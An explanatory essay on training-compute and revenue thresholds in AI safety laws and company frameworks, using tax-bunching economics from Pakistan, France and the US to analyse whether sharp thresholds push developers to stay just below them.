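# Sharp versus graduated obligations at AI risk thresholds, and the incentive to stay just below them

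## What AI risk thresholds are and what changes when one is crossed

An AI risk threshold is a level, set in a law or in a company's own safety policy, above which an AI model or its developer takes on extra duties. It may be based on the computation used to train the model, the developer's yearly revenue or some other measure. A developer below the threshold has few duties under the rule, while one above it may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents to a government office or pay an outside auditor. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and a bill before the US Congress would add national ones. Tax codes and labour laws contain many similar thresholds, and economists have found firms clustering just below some of them. The open questions for AI are whether developers have a similar incentive and whether duties that grow gradually would weaken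 it.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $499 million, and a customer offers it a $2 million contract that would yield $200,000 in profit. Ordinarily the company would sign. But if a safety law applies in full above $500 million in revenue, and complying would cost the company $4 million a year, the contract would lose money. The company might turn it down or arrange its accounts so that the income falls in the next year. It might also sign anyway, because it expects its revenue to be far past $500 million by the summer and would have to comply regardless. Three states use the $500 million threshold, but the other figures here are invented.

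### Cliffs, kinks and slopes

The *measured quantity* is whatever a rule compares with its threshold, which is revenue here and elsewhere may be training compute, headcount or a test result. The developer's choice depends on how the total cost of its obligations changes as that quantity rises. If the total jumps by a fixed amount at the threshold, the threshold is a *cliff*, which economists usually call a notch. If the total doesn't jump but rises more steeply from there on, the threshold is a *kink*. The *slope* is the extra cost of obligations for each extra unit of the measured quantity, such as a dollar of revenue.

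With a kink at $500 million instead of the $4 million cliff, obligations would cost nothing up to that threshold and two cents for every dollar above it.

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost under the cliff | Yearly cost under the kink |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | $0 | $0 |
| $501 million | $4 million | $20,000 |
| $600 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $700 million | $4 million | $4 million |

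A company with $700 million in revenue pays the same under both rules, but the company with the $2 million contract pays only $20,000 under the kink, so it keeps $180,000 of its profit and signs the contract.

*Graduated obligations* are duties that grow in several small steps or continuously. Each step is still a sharp increase, though a smaller one. If the law split the $4 million into eight steps of $500,000, the first step would still wipe out the profit on this contract.

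When many companies hold back in this way, the result is *bunching*, an excess of firms or models just below a threshold. Researchers measure this excess against a *counterfactual distribution*, an estimate of how the firms or models would be spread without the threshold. Refusing the contract is a *real response* because the company changes what it does, while moving the income on paper is a *reporting response* because only the declared number changes.

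Revenue is fairly easy to check. Other thresholds depend on a *designation*, a decision by a developer or a regulator that a model or company belongs in a higher tier of obligation, and people can dispute that decision as much as the number.

### Why lawmakers measure training compute

Most AI threshold laws start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, a running total that people often confuse with the speed of the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would take ten weeks to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws. Real training runs fall short of rated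 speed, so they would need more of these chips, though newer chips are faster.

Lawmakers worry about dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and they use compute as a stand-in for them. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies.

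Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that trains with less of it will generally get a less capable and so less risky model. If so, a company that shrinks its training run to stay below a threshold has partly done what the regulator wanted. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service co-written by Heim, finds that the link between initial training and ability has weakened, because models now also gain ability from computation while answering and from training data generated by other models. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* adds distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides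 of a compute threshold.

Both groups of researchers would use compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler recommend that crossing the compute threshold trigger notification and testing, and that the test results determine what safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards at the threshold as long as the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. Erben and colleagues would aim the filter at the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

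The current thresholds will become less selective. The Biden administration chose 10^26 for an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figure. Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The European threshold, 10^25, is ten times lower. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported, it will take about twenty months to rise from the European threshold to the American one.

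### The lines in force and pending in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied its duties on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 sets two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some reporting duties. If its annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer", and its main additional duties are to publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025).

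The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a floor of $100 million in compute cost and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has two tiers. *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (Davis Polk, 2026) describes the tiers, and *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) sets out the duties in each.

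Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 72 hours. From 2028, a company above the revenue threshold must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

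There is no federal law yet. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which used California's two thresholds. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's main addition would require large developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body that audits them and judges whether their safety work is adequate. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier-model rules as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and changed the thresholds. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

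| Rule | Measured quantity and line | Duties added at the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity | Erben and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents | Goodwin |
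| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly; report catastrophic-risk assessments to the state | ZwillGen |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute above 10^26 | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Digital Policy Alert |
| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Davis Polk; Digital Policy Alert |
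| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute above 10^26 | Basic duties modelled on California's | Illinois Senate Republicans |
| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; submit summaries of risks from internal use; annual independent audit from 2028 | Illinois Senate Republicans; Latham & Watkins |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Training compute above 10^26 | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents | DLA Piper |
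| | Also revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; retain a licensed verification organisation | DLA Piper |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute above 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | U.S. House of Representatives |
| | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and comply with a safety framework; annual compliance audit; risk summaries about every three months; registration and a fee | U.S. House of Representatives |
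| | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months | U.S. House of Representatives |

Unlike the American thresholds, the European one only creates a presumption when a model crosses it. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies models with high-impact capabilities as having "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in Annex XIII such as benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

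Articles 53 and 54 set out the duties of every general-purpose provider, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and, for companies outside the Union, a representative inside it. Article 55 contains most of the extra duties in the table. Crossing the threshold adds more duties for a developer that gives its model away under an open licence, because a model with systemic risk also loses an exemption from some of the basic duties.

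The federal draft required outside verification, the most intrusive duty, of every developer above $500 million in revenue. The bill requires it only of a new top tier, while the middle tier gets an ordinary compliance audit. The bill's middle tier also includes some companies that state laws place in their lighter tier. A laboratory with $60 million in sales over three years and $2 billion in spending is far below California's revenue line but would count as large under the bill. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the spending test in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". But a developer must meet both the sales and spending conditions, so a laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing would stay in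 the lowest tier.

The thresholds can also change. The Commission may amend the European threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would review the federal thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, leave open whether a threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, since the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would a growing number of small companies above it.

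### Capability thresholds inside companies

In addition to thresholds based on compute and revenue, there are capability thresholds, which developers write themselves. A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards under a developer's framework or a law. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer's framework to identify the company's risk thresholds and explain how it tests models against them, but the Act does not specify where to set them. Each company would choose its own thresholds and then be legally bound to comply with its framework, which would give it some reason to choose lenient ones.

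The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the usual structure. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, with two levels for each. A model is at *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological threat. It is at *Critical* if it could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

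Tests can only estimate these levels, so a model's tier can depend on how the rule treats uncertainty. Suppose the High threshold corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and evaluators can place a model only to within 10 points either way. If the company must prove that the capability is present, a model enters the higher tier only when its estimated score is above 70. If the company must rule the capability out, a model avoids the higher tier only when its estimated score is below 50. A model with an estimated score between 50 and 70 is therefore in the lower tier under the first rule and the higher tier under the second, even though the threshold is the same.

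A company makes a *precautionary designation* when it places a model in the higher tier because it cannot rule the capability out. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. The European presumption similarly puts the burden on the provider, which has to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is less capable than one would expect from its compute.

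### Which lines are cliffs, and how high they are

Nearly all of these thresholds are cliffs. A company that passes $500 million in revenue takes on all the duties for large developers, and those duties are the same whether it ends the year at $501 million or $50 billion. None of the laws increases the burden with each FLOP or dollar above the threshold, so none contains a pure kink. Some duties do grow with risk once a developer has crossed the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the verification organisation would report at least twice a year, and more often if it found more severe risks. The bill has three cliffs, which makes it more graduated than the state laws, though each cliff is still a large step. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are cliffs as well, and part of the burden is delay, because a release has to wait until the safeguards are ready.

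The heavier American duties apply only when a company meets two or more conditions at once, so the effect of crossing a given threshold depends on which conditions the company already meets. For a start-up that has already trained a very large model, the revenue threshold is the one that matters. A company whose revenue passed $500 million long ago, but which has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, would take on both the lighter and the heavier duties with one large training run. Crossing the compute threshold also appears to be permanent, because the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. Revenue and spending are recalculated every month, so a company can drop back below those thresholds.

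The EU threshold is less sharp because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and a provider above that line can contest its classification. If the systemic-risk duties cost C per year, p is the chance that a model just below the line is designated anyway, and r is the chance that a provider just above it wins its rebuttal, then the expected yearly cost is pC just below the line and (1 − r)C just above it. Crossing the line therefore adds (1 − r − p)C. If both chances were one in ten, the increase would be 0.8C, a fifth less than under a strict threshold. This discretion weakens the motive to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it leaves everyone near the line less certain about which duties will apply.

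The three state laws set their thresholds in the same place, so a developer that crosses them takes on the costs of all three at once. Different thresholds would have spread those costs over three modest steps. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which in practice means every major developer. One framework can meet much of what all three laws require, so the combined cost is less than the sum of the three, but the Illinois audit is an additional expense.

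The laws set the penalties, but the cost of compliance depends on what lawyers, evaluators and auditors charge. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual sales for a company just over the revenue threshold, so crossing it would add fairly little expense for a developer willing to break the law and accept the bad publicity. The FRONTIER Act would be harsher. Its maximum is also $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a new violation, so a developer without a required framework could be fined $30 million in a month. The fine for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day.

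In deciding whether to cross a threshold, a developer should count only the costs it would not have paid anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any of these laws required one, so for them the framework duty adds legal exposure and some paperwork. A company that has never run a dangerous-capability test would have to hire people to do it, so crossing the same threshold would cost it much more.

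## Why a jump in obligations makes firms stop just below the line

A company nearing a threshold where its obligations jump compares the cost of the new duties with the profit it would lose by staying below it. A simple model of that choice predicts which developers would stop just below a compute threshold. The model's dollar figures are invented for illustration.

### A developer choosing how much compute to use

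Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute. A run of 10^26 operations has x = 26, and each extra unit is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude. Without any rule, the developer would choose x₀, the amount that earns it the most profit. With less compute its model would be weaker and sell worse, and with more the extra chips would cost more than they brought in. If the developer chooses x instead of x₀, it loses

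(k/2)(x − x₀)²

where k is a measure of how quickly profit falls as the developer moves away from its best choice. The square is a reasonable approximation because almost any smooth profit curve looks like a parabola near its peak. Suppose k is $1,000 million per squared order of magnitude. Trimming compute by 10% then costs the developer about $1 million, halving it costs about $45 million, and cutting it to a tenth costs $500 million.

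Now add a law with a threshold at T, where crossing costs a fixed amount F. A developer whose x₀ is at or below T trains as planned. One that wants more than T can train at x₀ and pay F, or stop at T and lose (k/2)(x₀ − T)². Any choice in between would incur the full F and some lost profit as well. The developer therefore stops at the threshold when (k/2)(x₀ − T)² is less than F, which is the same as

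x₀ − T < √(2F/k)

If F is $20 million, the right-hand side is √0.04, or 0.2. With a threshold of 10^26, every developer that wanted between 10^26 and 10^26.2 (1.58 × 10^26) operations stops at 10^26. A developer that wanted 1.3 × 10^26 gives up $6.5 million in profit to avoid $20 million in duties. One that wanted 2 × 10^26 would lose $45 million in profit by stopping, so it crosses the threshold and accepts the duties.

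The model predicts a cluster of training runs at the threshold and none between 10^26 and 1.58 × 10^26. If desired sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a fifth of the runs planned between 10^26 and 10^27 would end up at the threshold. Runs planned above 1.58 × 10^26 would not shrink, because F is the same for all of them.

| Cost of crossing (F) | Sensitivity of profit (k) | √(2F/k) | Largest planned run that stops at the threshold |
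|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $1,000 million | 0.02 | 1.05 times the threshold |
| $5 million | $1,000 million | 0.1 | 1.26 times |
| $20 million | $1,000 million | 0.2 | 1.58 times |
| $80 million | $1,000 million | 0.4 | 2.51 times |
| $20 million | $250 million | 0.4 | 2.51 times |
| $20 million | $4,000 million | 0.1 | 1.26 times |

The gap grows with the square root of F because the profit curve is flat at its top. A developer at its most profitable level of compute loses almost nothing by cutting compute slightly, so even a low F justifies a small cut. Each further cut costs more than the last. Reducing F a hundredfold, from $20 million to $0.2 million, therefore narrows the gap only tenfold, and quadrupling F only doubles it. As a result, light duties cause more bunching than their cost suggests.

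The value of k would be high for a laboratory whose sales depend on having the best model, and low for one whose customers would hardly notice a slightly smaller model. F also differs between companies, since one that already does some of the required work, or will cross the threshold next year anyway, saves less by holding back.

### A kink has a weaker pull

At a kink, the developer pays nothing for reaching the threshold and then s for each order of magnitude above it. Its best choice is x₀ − s/k or the threshold, whichever is higher. Suppose s is $20 million, so that the obligations for a run of 10^27 operations cost the same as under the cliff. If k is $1,000 million, s/k is 0.02. Only developers that wanted up to 1.05 × 10^26 operations stop at the threshold, compared with 1.58 × 10^26 under the cliff.

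The larger developers still respond to the kink. Each cuts its compute by about 4.5%, because a slightly smaller run now saves a little money. No empty stretch appears above the threshold, and halving the slope halves the range of developers that stop, with no square root involved. A tiny cut in compute can save the whole $20 million at a cliff, but only a tiny amount at a kink.

### Working backwards from the data

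Researchers can't observe x₀, so they have to infer it from the sizes that firms or people ended up with after any response to the threshold.

Researchers count the observations in narrow bins, set aside the bins around the threshold, and fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the rest. The curve across the gap is their counterfactual distribution. The excess just below the threshold is the actual count minus the curve, and the *missing mass* just above it is the curve minus the actual count. At a cliff, the excess observations should all have moved down from above the threshold, so they set aside more bins above it until the excess equals the missing mass.

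Suppose the fitted curve predicts 50 models per order of magnitude around 10^26 operations, and there are ten more models than expected just below that threshold. Those ten would otherwise have been spread over the 0.2 orders of magnitude above it. Of the developers that held back, the one that wanted the most compute would therefore have used about 1.58 × 10^26 operations. For that developer, stopping below the threshold costs the same as crossing it, so F = k × 0.2²/2, or 2% of k. If k is $1,000 million, crossing costs $20 million.

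Bunching alone gives only the ratio of F to k. Tax researchers know F from the tax code, so they use the ratio to estimate how strongly people respond. A researcher studying an AI law would more likely want to find F, which would require a separate estimate of k. Because the formula squares the gap, overestimating the gap by 20% would make the estimated cost 44% too high.

The sample would also be far smaller. Tax studies draw on hundreds of thousands or millions of returns, but only a few dozen models are anywhere near 10^26. If the curve predicts five models in the bin below the threshold and researchers find eight, chance alone would produce eight or more about 13% of the time.

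Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied this reasoning to kinks in the American income tax, where the rate on each additional dollar rises at a bracket boundary. He wanted to estimate the *elasticity* of reported income, which is the percentage change in the income people report when the share they keep of an extra dollar changes by 1%. At a small kink, the elasticity is roughly the largest percentage by which any taxpayer who bunches there cuts their income, divided by the percentage fall in the share they keep.

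Saez found bunching only at the income where tax first becomes due and at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash benefit for low-income workers. Only self-employed people bunched at the tax credit's kink, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. The absence of bunching at the other kinks fits the model above, in which a modest change in slope moves people very little. It could also mean that people didn't know where the kinks were or couldn't adjust their incomes, and researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations by studying a kink.

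### Pakistan's income tax

*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) presents a way to measure such obstacles at a cliff. Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), includes a version of the study with the derivations and detailed results.

Pakistan applied each higher income tax rate to the taxpayer's whole income, not just the income above the bracket boundary as many countries do, so the tax owed jumped at every boundary. The rate rose from 0 to 25% in thirteen jumps for self-employed people and from 0 to 20% in twenty for employees. A self-employed person with an income of 500,000 rupees would owe 12,500 rupees more in tax after earning one more rupee. Kleven and Waseem had every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million.

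A person earning 505,000 rupees earned 5,000 more than someone earning 500,000 but paid at least 12,500 more in tax, so they took home at least 7,500 less. Kleven and Waseem call the range just above a cliff *strictly dominated*, because anyone in it could have both more money and more leisure by earning less. If everyone understood the tax and could adjust their income freely, the range would be empty. The number of people still in it therefore measures *frictions*, such as fixed working hours, the trouble of changing one's income, or not knowing about the cliff.

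Researchers can use this measure to correct the observed excess for frictions. If half the expected number of people remain in the dominated range, only half of those with a reason to move have moved, and the excess below the cliff would be twice as large without frictions. In general, if a fraction a of the expected people remain, researchers divide the observed excess by 1 − a. In the AI example, if half the developers that wanted to stop at 10^26 could not change their plans, the excess would be five models instead of ten. An uncorrected calculation would then put the gap at 0.1 and the cost of crossing at $5 million, a quarter of its true value.

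Waseem reports sharp bunching below every cliff in the ranges analysed. At the four upper cliffs for self-employed people, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the counterfactual distribution. The missing mass faded out about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each cliff, so the most responsive people had cut their reported incomes by around 10%. Yet 51% to 86% of the self-employed expected in the dominated ranges were still there. Without frictions, bunching would have been two to seven times as large. Employees bunched much less, and about 90% of those in dominated ranges did not respond.

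These large responses came from small elasticities, mostly between 0.05 and 0.25 for self-employed people and about 0.05 or lower for employees. Small elasticities were enough because the response again follows a square root. In Kleven and Waseem's approximation, the percentage cut in income is the square root of the product of the elasticity and the jump, with the jump measured as a share of take-home income. With an elasticity of 0.1 and a jump of 2.5%, the last person to bunch cuts their income by 5%. A kink that lowered the share kept from each extra rupee by the same 2.5% would lead the last buncher to cut their income by only 0.25%, a twentieth as much.

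Frictions also weakened with time. Almost everyone in a dominated range left it within three years, although new people kept arriving. Some people in these ranges had apparently misunderstood the tax, since 15% to 30% of them filed returns on which the tax did not match the stated income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a cliff. Researchers who look for bunching in the first year of an AI law might therefore find less than they would later, though a large developer with a legal department is unlikely to overlook a threshold.

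The correction for frictions does not apply as well to compute. A run slightly above 10^26 costs more than one at the threshold but also yields a slightly better model, so a developer might reasonably choose it. Revenue is closer to the Pakistani case. In the earlier example, crossing $500 million cost a company $4 million a year, and it made a 10% profit on an additional contract. It would need another $40 million in revenue to recover the cost, so its profit would be lower anywhere between $500 million and $540 million than at the threshold.

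Some companies would pass through that range anyway because they expect to grow. Kleven and Waseem considered whether people might similarly accept a loss this year because higher earnings now lead to higher wages later. This would shrink the dominated range from the top, since people far above the cliff have more to gain from continuing. They therefore repeated the estimate using only the lower half of the range, and the share who had not responded barely changed. The same check would be less reassuring for AI companies, whose revenue can double in a year.

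Rounding also caused some of the apparent bunching, because roughly 60% of self-employed filers reported their income in whole thousands and the cliffs were at round numbers too. Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the people who did not round. For the full sample, they compared each cliff with equally round incomes that had no cliff. Compute thresholds are also round numbers, and a developer that states its compute as "about 10^26" may simply be rounding.

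### How much bunching can reveal

All these calculations depend on the fitted curve, which covers the one part of the distribution where the threshold has distorted the data. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, showed that this is a serious problem because the amount of bunching depends both on how far people will move to stay at the threshold and on how many wanted to be slightly above it. Researchers can't separate these two factors using only the size of the excess.

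In the AI example, ten extra models at 10^26 implied a gap of 0.2 because the curve put 50 models in each order of magnitude. If 100 developers per order of magnitude had wanted to be just above the threshold, the same ten models would imply a gap of 0.1 and a crossing cost of $5 million. With only 25, the gap would be 0.4 and the cost $80 million. The developers that stopped all have models at 10^26, so we can't tell from the models' final sizes what sizes the developers originally wanted.

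Blomquist and colleagues prove that, at a tax kink, any positive elasticity can fit the observed incomes perfectly if it is paired with the right smooth distribution of preferences. They construct an example in which elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same distribution of incomes. Bunching at a kink shows that the elasticity is above zero, so it is evidence that people respond, but the amount of bunching does not show how strongly.

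Defenders of the method had argued that the choice of curve hardly matters when a kink is small, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, which researchers are trying to find.

They then recalculated one of Saez's cases, married couples filing jointly in the 1960s, at the point where the tax rate on extra income rose from zero to about 16%. Saez's preferred estimate of the elasticity was 0.17. The table gives the results of Saez's method and of a polynomial method that Chetty and colleagues introduced in 2011. The last column gives the range of elasticities that fit the data if the density of preferences inside the window stays between its values at the two edges.

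| Income excluded on each side of the kink | Saez's method | Polynomial method | Range allowed by the weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

Researchers usually choose the window by looking at a graph, and here that choice alone changes the estimate from Saez's method more than fourfold. With the widest window, the allowed range includes every value between zero and one. Early studies that compared people before and after tax changes mostly found elasticities above one, but later studies found them between zero and one. *The Econometrics of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Blomquist, Hausman and Newey, 2023) reviews work from 2015 that had already shown researchers cannot determine the average response from a kink when people's preferences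 differ in more general ways.

Cliffs may avoid part of the problem. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, prove that researchers can work out the elasticity from a cliff, because the width of the hole above it depends on how far people are willing to move. In the AI model, an observed hole from 10^26 to 1.58 × 10^26 would give the gap of 0.2 directly, however many developers had wanted to be inside it. Blomquist and colleagues accept the proof but doubt its practical value. It relies on a particular formula for preferences, and real data seldom contain a clean hole. In Pakistan, frictions left so many self-employed people above each cliff that no large hole appeared.

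For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues calculate bounds on the elasticity by limiting how steeply the distribution of preferences can rise or fall. They applied this to self-employed married people at the tax credit's kink. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.77, while the lower bound was 0.48, and an estimate that also used people's other characteristics was 0.55. Under a standard formula, the best top tax rate would be 37% with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% with an elasticity of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the estimates varied little across methods. Bertanha and colleagues recommend trying all the available methods and trusting a result more if it holds across them.

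A better solution is to find out what the distribution looks like without the threshold. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) says that researchers often have such a comparison, from a place that lacks the threshold or from the years before it changed. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis, based on joint work with four other economists, has a good example. Most Pakistani companies paid the greater of 35% of their profits and 0.5% of their turnover in tax. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, which creates a kink there, and companies bunched heavily around it. In 2008 the government suspended the turnover tax and the bunching disappeared. In 2010 it set the turnover rate at 1%, which moved the kink to 2.86%, and the bunching moved too, which no choice of polynomial could explain.

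Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, show that if researchers know the distribution without the kink, they can put tight bounds on the average elasticity even when people respond in different ways. Using the tax records of self-employed Norwegians from 2006 to 2018, they conclude that the average elasticity was at most 0.073, or 0.161 if getting richer by itself makes people work much less. However, they estimated that distribution by fitting a curve outside an excluded window, so the Norwegian numbers are still open to the original objection. They list better sources for the distribution, including experiments and comparisons with firms, states or age groups that face different rules.

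Researchers can make few comparisons of this kind for AI laws. The leading developers sell in all the states that have thresholds, so there is no unaffected group of similar companies. Models trained before the laws existed are an imperfect reference, because typical training runs grow so quickly that last year's distribution of sizes is a poor guide to this year's. Researchers might learn more if a legislature moved a threshold and the cluster of models just below it moved too.

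### Conduct, paperwork and harm

Even a perfect estimate of the excess would not show how firms got below the line. Pakistan had another cliff, which applied to people who earned at least half their income from self-employment. It classified them as self-employed and taxed all their income at the self-employed rates, which were 6 percentage points higher on average for people near the line. A large cluster formed just below one half, and the most responsive people had lowered their self-employment share by as much as 37 percentage points. Waseem could not determine whether they had relabelled their income or actually done less self-employed work.

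The same thing can happen in the compute model. Suppose a developer can either train with less compute, at the cost described by k, or underreport its compute, for instance by leaving out some operations. Let the cost of underreporting, including the legal risk, follow the same formula with a lower sensitivity of $250 million. The cheapest way to get below the threshold is then to make a fifth of the reduction by using less compute and four-fifths by underreporting. With F at $20 million, developers that wanted to use up to 2.8 × 10^26 operations now report 10^26, but the one at the upper limit trains with about 2.3 × 10^26. A researcher would see more developers clustered at the threshold and might conclude that they were very willing to shrink their models, when most of the reduction came from underreporting.

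Researchers need additional evidence to tell whether companies bunch by changing production or by misreporting. The kink gave the Pakistani companies almost no reason to change their output, so explaining the bunching through production alone would require an output elasticity of 133, which is implausibly high. Waseem and colleagues concluded that companies were hiding profits, and that taxing turnover instead reduced the hidden amount by the equivalent of about two-thirds of taxable profit. This estimate hardly changed when they assumed output elasticities from 0 to 5.

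In June 2010, Pakistan announced a higher tax on business partnerships and applied it to the tax year that was about to end. Partnerships that continued to file reported more than 50% less taxable income, relative to sole proprietors, whose rates had not changed. Very little of that fall could have come from doing less business, because the partnerships had already earned most of that year's income when the tax was announced. For AI, cloud providers' records of chip use would be a more direct way to check whether a developer had trained a smaller model or only declared one.

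Bunching does not measure public harm either. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) treats the welfare effects of tax notches separately from the estimation of responses to them. In the compute model, with F at $20 million and desired sizes evenly spread, developers that really shrink their training runs lose about $6.7 million each on average. The effect on everyone else depends on whether a model held to 10^26 operations is also less dangerous, or whether its developer has made up the lost ability by other means, such as distillation. Both kinds of model would appear in the same bin, so a regulator would have to test them to tell them apart.

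## What tax, firm-size and financial thresholds have shown

Under French labour law, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, an elected staff body with its own budget and paid hours for its members. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the Labour Ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. In French tax returns, far more companies report 49 employees than 50, and economists have argued for more than a decade about whether those companies really stayed small.

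### A small cliff and a kink at 50 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, assumed that they did. Their data were tax returns for about 2.2 million companies a year from 1995 to 2007, and their main estimates came from manufacturers in 2000.

Their counterfactual distribution is a power law, which company sizes follow in many countries. Each doubling of size cuts the number of companies by the same proportion, so the distribution forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. The French line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. From about 59 employees it is straight again, parallel to the first part but lower. A fixed cost of crossing the threshold would produce the bulge and the dip, but not the lower line, which implies a cost that grows with each employee and makes every company above the threshold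 somewhat smaller.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on the wages of everyone in a company of 50 or more, minus a fixed amount of about 94% of one worker's annual pay. They suggest that companies recover some money because the required records help them run the business. At the 50th employee, the total cost is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's annual pay. That was roughly €6,700 a year. The French threshold is therefore a small cliff followed by a kink. The 2.3% figure depends heavily on how quickly a company's output is assumed to grow with its workforce, and other plausible assumptions gave results from 0.7% to 5.9%.

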